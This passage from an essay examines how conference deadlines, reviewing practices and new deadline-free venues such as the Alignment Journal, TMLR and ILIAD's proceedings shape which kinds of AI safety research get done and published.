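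Workshop papers also count for little on a CV, and presenting one in person can require a flight to Seoul or Sydney. Trustworthy AI for Good offered travel money to some authors. Presenting a virtual poster avoids the fare, but the presenter loses most of the chance to meet people.

### Going in person

In 2024, advocates of attending conferences argued that safety researchers were missing relevant work by following only their own forums. They suggested reading all 600 or so titles in a poster session, picking about 60, and reading those abstracts to choose 12 to 20 posters to visit. Authors at their posters can often point out, in under a minute, an assumption that makes a result irrelevant, or describe failed attempts that they left out of the paper. Experienced researchers replied that they benefited mostly from meeting people, since many of the papers would not hold up and they could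 read the important ones online months earlier. They thought newcomers had more to gain from the posters.

*My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* describes feedback that reviews rarely provide. Its author works on singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn, and presented a poster at the interpretability workshop. Several people there had read the online material about the theory and decided it was too hard for them. The author now hopes to write a gentler introduction.

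### AI feedback before the deadline

Authors can now get comments before they submit. For ICLR 2027, Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool, which uses Gemini models to look for errors in proofs, weaknesses in experiments and unclear writing. Each author could have one paper checked between 11 and 18 September, and only the authors saw the results. Most could expect comments within 12 hours, which left at least a week before the paper deadline. Papers uploaded to the tool in the last day or two of that period might get a less thorough check, so authors had a reason to finish a draft early.

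ICLR (2026) reports a survey of authors who were offered the tool at ICML. Among respondents with experimental results, 31% said the feedback had prompted them to run new experiments. Among those with theoretical results, 35.4% said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. If these answers are typical, many papers were about to be submitted without work that their authors thought worth doing once the feedback pointed it out.

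These figures may well not be typical. Google staff co-wrote the announcement, which omits the number of responses, and the figures cover only authors who chose to respond. Some authors may have run experiments just to head off a likely complaint from reviewers. According to the announcement, the tool can miss real flaws and mark correct statements as wrong, so authors have to check its comments in the same weeks they are finishing the paper.

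## Which problems the calendar favours, and venues without deadlines

The most serious charge against the conference calendar is that it draws researchers towards some problems and away from others. According to this argument, universities and funders reward papers accepted at leading conferences. To get one accepted, a team has to finish something between deadlines and convince reviewers who may not know the subject. A measurable result on an existing AI model, such as a higher score on a standard test, is easier to finish and judge than a new theory, so researchers who need papers choose problems that produce such results within months. Those who succeed get jobs, supervise students and review later papers, so the preference can last even if nobody thinks these problems matter most.

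Some people who worry about AI risk believe that academics who try to do responsible, high-value work will nearly always lose out on funding and tenure, and eventually leave. Others make the milder claim that money and attention in academia are only loosely tied to good research, so some people manage to do valuable work and many don't.

Either way, the argument depends on researchers needing to publish papers, and not all of them do. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes safety research moving from universities to AI companies and non-profits, which have more resources and can work faster. A company researcher with a secure job can ignore a conference more easily than a doctoral student.

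### Easy subproblems or tight feedback

Safety researchers argued about these incentives on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can. The opening post of *The role of academia in AI Safety* called for more peer-reviewed papers. Its author accepted many complaints about academia, including publication races and poor reviews, but thought safety researchers spent too long on high-level ideas. The author argued that writing papers would force them to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems and give the field the "tight feedback" it needs.

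One critic replied that people who have to publish will concentrate on what they can do with current AI systems, pick subproblems "that don't take that long to solve", and neglect the core difficulties. The post's author conceded that some of this would happen, but he thought that researchers who chased imperfect measures of progress would still be better off than those who could hardly measure progress at all.

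The central disagreement is whether anyone can yet break alignment into smaller problems without losing what makes it hard. Another participant doubted it, arguing that in a field with no agreed methods, progress tends to come from one person or a small, close group, and that anyone who could simplify the problem usefully may already have done the hardest part. The post's author answered that people always solve complicated problems by breaking them up, and that breakthroughs come from understanding a problem in detail.

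Both sides used interpretability as an example. One commenter said that companies and independent researchers had made most of the progress on mechanistic interpretability, even though the problem was well defined enough for academics. The post's author replied that academics had developed important earlier methods for explaining AI decisions. They eventually agreed that the best place to do a project depends on the project and the people. Nobody offered figures on what academics or anyone else worked on.

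### What the conferences publish

In July 2026, a team published a count of the papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. They used an AI model to sort all 55,794 papers, based on their titles and abstracts, into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects.

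It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety. The yearly number rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 count excludes NeurIPS, and safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. This growth would be very unlikely if the calendar shut out safety research in general, so the selection argument has to be about which kinds of safety research get in.

| Subject | Accepted papers | What researchers do |
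|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Study what happens inside AI models |
| Alignment training | 457 | Train models to behave as intended |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Protect models against inputs designed to fool them |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Attack models to find harmful behaviour |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Find ways to supervise work that people can't easily check |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 55 | Test whether models could help cause serious harm |
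| Agent foundations | 27 | Develop theories of how goal-directed systems reason and act |
| Control | 9 | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do |
| Model organisms | 5 | Build models with deliberate flaws in order to study them |

Interpretability and alignment training together account for almost half of the safety papers. There are 24 interpretability papers for every one on agent foundations, which is the subject in the table that is closest to foundational alignment research. This is roughly what one would expect if the selection argument is right.

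But deadlines don't explain the low counts for control and model organisms. Research on both is largely experimental, and a team can often produce a measurable result in a few months, yet both have even fewer papers than agent foundations. They are newer subjects, which may be part of the reason. The classifier could also give each paper only one subject, so it might have put a paper about a deliberately deceptive model under scheming and deception, which has 34 papers.

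The classifier could also have put theoretical safety work under general capabilities, since an abstract about decision theory may never mention safety. The boundaries between the four classes are fuzzy, and the count leaves out preprints, forum posts, workshop papers and rejected conference submissions. Testing the selection argument would require knowing how many people work on each subject, how many papers they submit and how many are accepted. If only a few dozen people work on agent foundations, 27 papers might be a respectable number.

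Who writes the papers may matter too. The team behind the count also searched the papers' full text for links to known safety organisations and funders, and found them in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 but only 150 of the 954 it could check from 2026. The search missed some links, but most of the growth seems to come from machine learning researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. They probably brought their usual experimental methods, and might have done so whatever the submission dates were.

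Better AI models also gave researchers more to experiment on. *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a 2025 progress report from the organisers of a conference on theoretical alignment research, criticises safety work at machine learning conferences for being heavily slanted towards near-term concerns and experimental methods. But it says this is partly for good reasons, because capable models can guide theory and make useful tests possible.

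### Long projects and short timelines

Defenders of the calendar can reply that nobody has to meet the next deadline. With three main-track deadlines a year, a team with a two-year project could skip five and submit to the sixth. Waiting works for a researcher with a permanent post and other papers coming out, but it is much harder for someone on a one-year fellowship or a student who will apply for jobs before the project ends. Lee's objection that people plan smaller projects from the start when they expect to submit every few months also applies here.

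Another reply depends on AI timelines, which are estimates of how soon AI will become powerful enough to be very dangerous. If little time is left, a theory that takes ten years to develop may arrive too late to help, while a modest improvement to today's training methods could be useful immediately. In that case, a calendar favouring quick results would be an advantage.

Safety researchers have also used short timelines to argue against academia. The critic in the Effective Altruism Forum debate said that academia might solve alignment in 100 years, "but we need it in 10". He still wanted more long-term work, because he thought powerful AI would be so different from current systems that small improvements to current ones wouldn't help much. Whether short timelines favour conference-sized projects therefore depends on how much research on today's models will carry over to later ones. Short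 timelines also don't justify waiting six months to present a paper.

AI research agents complicate the reply further. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) calls experiments the most obvious part of alignment research for current AI to take over. He groups designing measures and tests with conceptual work, which he expects to need different capabilities. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on ten problems that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model and used the scores to improve the method. The best agent methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and giving the agents the humans' ideas to start from didn't improve the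 results.

The researchers had at most eight hours, so a longer contest might have had a different result. The experiment also left out problems with no reliable score, such as how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors. But if agents can now do much of the work that fits between two deadlines, human researchers have more reason to work on questions that take longer. They would be discouraged from doing so if their careers still depended on how many papers they publish.

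### From ILIAD to the Alignment Journal

Some alignment researchers have tried to build their own venues. One such venue, ILIAD, drew about 120 people to Berkeley, California, in August and September 2024. Its organisers wanted to publish papers that were more rigorous than forum posts but unlikely to suit a machine learning conference. The first issue of the proceedings contained nine papers and came out more than eight months after the meeting. *Proceedings of ILIAD* calls this delay silly, "doubly so in a short-timeline world", and says turnaround should take two months at most.

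The organisers blamed inexperience and said the proceedings were nobody's main priority. They had also assigned reviews at random among the people who submitted papers, so reviewers often judged work outside their expertise. Choosing good reviewers takes an editor's time, whatever the size of the venue. Authors make the same complaint about reviewers at the big conferences, and this was a small specialist meeting with about 25 submissions or fewer.

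For the second conference, ODYSSEY, held in August 2025, the organisers set a soft deadline of 25 June and offered to pay reviewers. A useful review earned $200 and an excellent one $400. One reviewer per paper could earn another $100 for writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. Payments came to about $850 per paper. First reviews arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors after the conference. Payment depended on a review's quality, not its speed, so the approaching meeting may have kept the first reviews on time. The organisers said they couldn't separate the effect of the meeting from that of the payments.

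Some of the same people then founded the Alignment Journal, which focuses on foundational alignment research. They considered starting a conference but chose a journal because they wanted to publish papers continuously, and a yearly deadline would make authors wait. Running a conference would also take a lot of work that had little to do with reviewing. A conference can draft its authors as reviewers because all the papers arrive together, but the founders wanted reviewers from neighbouring fields such as mathematics and philosophy. They also thought artificial deadlines make reviewing sloppier.

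They didn't want to give up deadlines entirely, though, because they believe dates motivate authors. They planned to give awards at regular intervals, each with a cut-off date. An author who misses a cut-off can still submit the next day and loses only the chance at that award.

The founders hope to motivate reviewers with payment, as a deadline would. They planned to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. One proposed formula started at $100 plus $20 a page, doubled that for an excellent review, and added $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week limit and $300 for the reviewer abstract. A competent review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600, while an excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The founders called this an experiment they might change or drop. Some government employees and foreign students can't legally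 accept such payments, so the founders intended to let reviewers donate the money to charity.

The journal began by inviting selected authors. It planned to open to everyone in October 2026 and did so on 22 October (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*). At the opening, its home page listed four papers under review, including one on a mathematical model of what happens when an AI system pursues an imperfect version of human values. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three, and visitors to the site could nominate themselves for the remaining places. It is too early to know how quickly the journal will reach decisions, or whether universities will give its papers much weight.

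Even if the journal succeeds, it won't isolate the effect of removing deadlines, because its editors also choose different papers than conferences do. They want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. They normally reject benchmark papers, along with interpretability papers that describe what is inside a model without making a formal claim about what such findings can establish. They would reject many papers that do well at NeurIPS, regardless of when they were submitted.

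### When papers can arrive on any day

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has had rolling submission since its launch in 2022, so problems have had more time to appear. At launch, TMLR had more than 150 action editors, who manage the review of individual papers, and said it could handle 150 submissions a month, which matches the default limit of 12 papers a year per editor in its guide. If more papers came, the journal would temporarily pause submissions, because its founders had ruled out longer waits and heavier workloads.

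TMLR used to receive 500 papers in about 60 days. By 2026 it was receiving 500 in 19 days, or nearly 800 a month. On 17 June, it announced annual limits on submissions per author, which began in July. That summer it also started an experiment in which every paper gets one AI-written review alongside the human ones, restricted to checking whether the work is sound. Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, then took ten papers that were heading for rejection without full review and invited their authors to discuss them. Most of the authors could not answer basic or technical questions about their work.

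TMLR plans more changes for January 2027, described in *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). Some authors will have to pass an automated interview about their paper before it goes to reviewers. All authors will have to explain how the paper fits into their wider research plans, and the editors will expect much more ambitious projects than they did a year or two ago. The editors are responding to AI tools that make individual papers easy to produce. TMLR authors have always been free to take as long as they liked, but the editors now think they need a push towards larger projects.

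Preprint servers have no deadlines either, and their moderators can't keep up with submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as in September 2024. These generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. On 1 October, arXiv introduced new limits on how often anyone can submit.

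Submissions to NeurIPS and ICLR have grown in the same way despite fixed dates, so rolling submission can't be the main cause. But it removes one natural limit, since an author can send in another paper every week, and editors have to replace that limit with a rule. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) sets out one such rule for a shared reviewing service that takes language research papers in several rounds a year. The service received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. Since October, each paper has needed a qualified person willing to review or to manage reviews. Papers without one enter a lottery for any remaining places. This is hard on newcomers, including people who come to AI safety from other fields, although the service plans to mentor those who don't yet qualify.

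One compromise is to accept papers all year and still hold an annual conference. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), whose papers are presented at such a conference, dropped its single yearly deadline on 29 October 2026. It covers reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards. The editors said that when all papers arrive at once, they assign reviewers by availability rather than expertise, and they have to announce all decisions together even when a paper needs more discussion.

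To present at the 2027 conference, authors must now have a paper accepted by a date likely to fall around May. They can't control how long review takes, so submitting early is safest. Some may still rush in spring, but a paper that misses the date stays in review and can go to the following year's meeting without starting again with new reviewers.

### Raffel's three proposals

Raffel expects larger changes, because AI agents can already write workshop-quality papers with little human help. In June 2026 he proposed three kinds of venue, listed roughly from most to least ridiculous. One is a paper journal that accepts only handwritten submissions with hand-drawn diagrams. An author could still copy out an AI's work, but the tedium would discourage most people. Another is a fully automatic journal, where AI reviewers would decide within minutes and a small fee would cover the cost. Acceptance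 there would mean only that a paper met the most basic requirements.

Raffel's last proposal, a conference with no submissions, would change what researchers aim for. A committee would invite people who had published influential work in the past year or so. Researchers could post a project anywhere once it was ready, and others would judge it after trying to use it. Raffel thinks a year is usually long enough to get some reliable sense of a paper's importance. That may hold for a new training method, which other teams can test within weeks. But a theoretical result in alignment might go unused for several years, and a committee looking back only one year would probably miss it.
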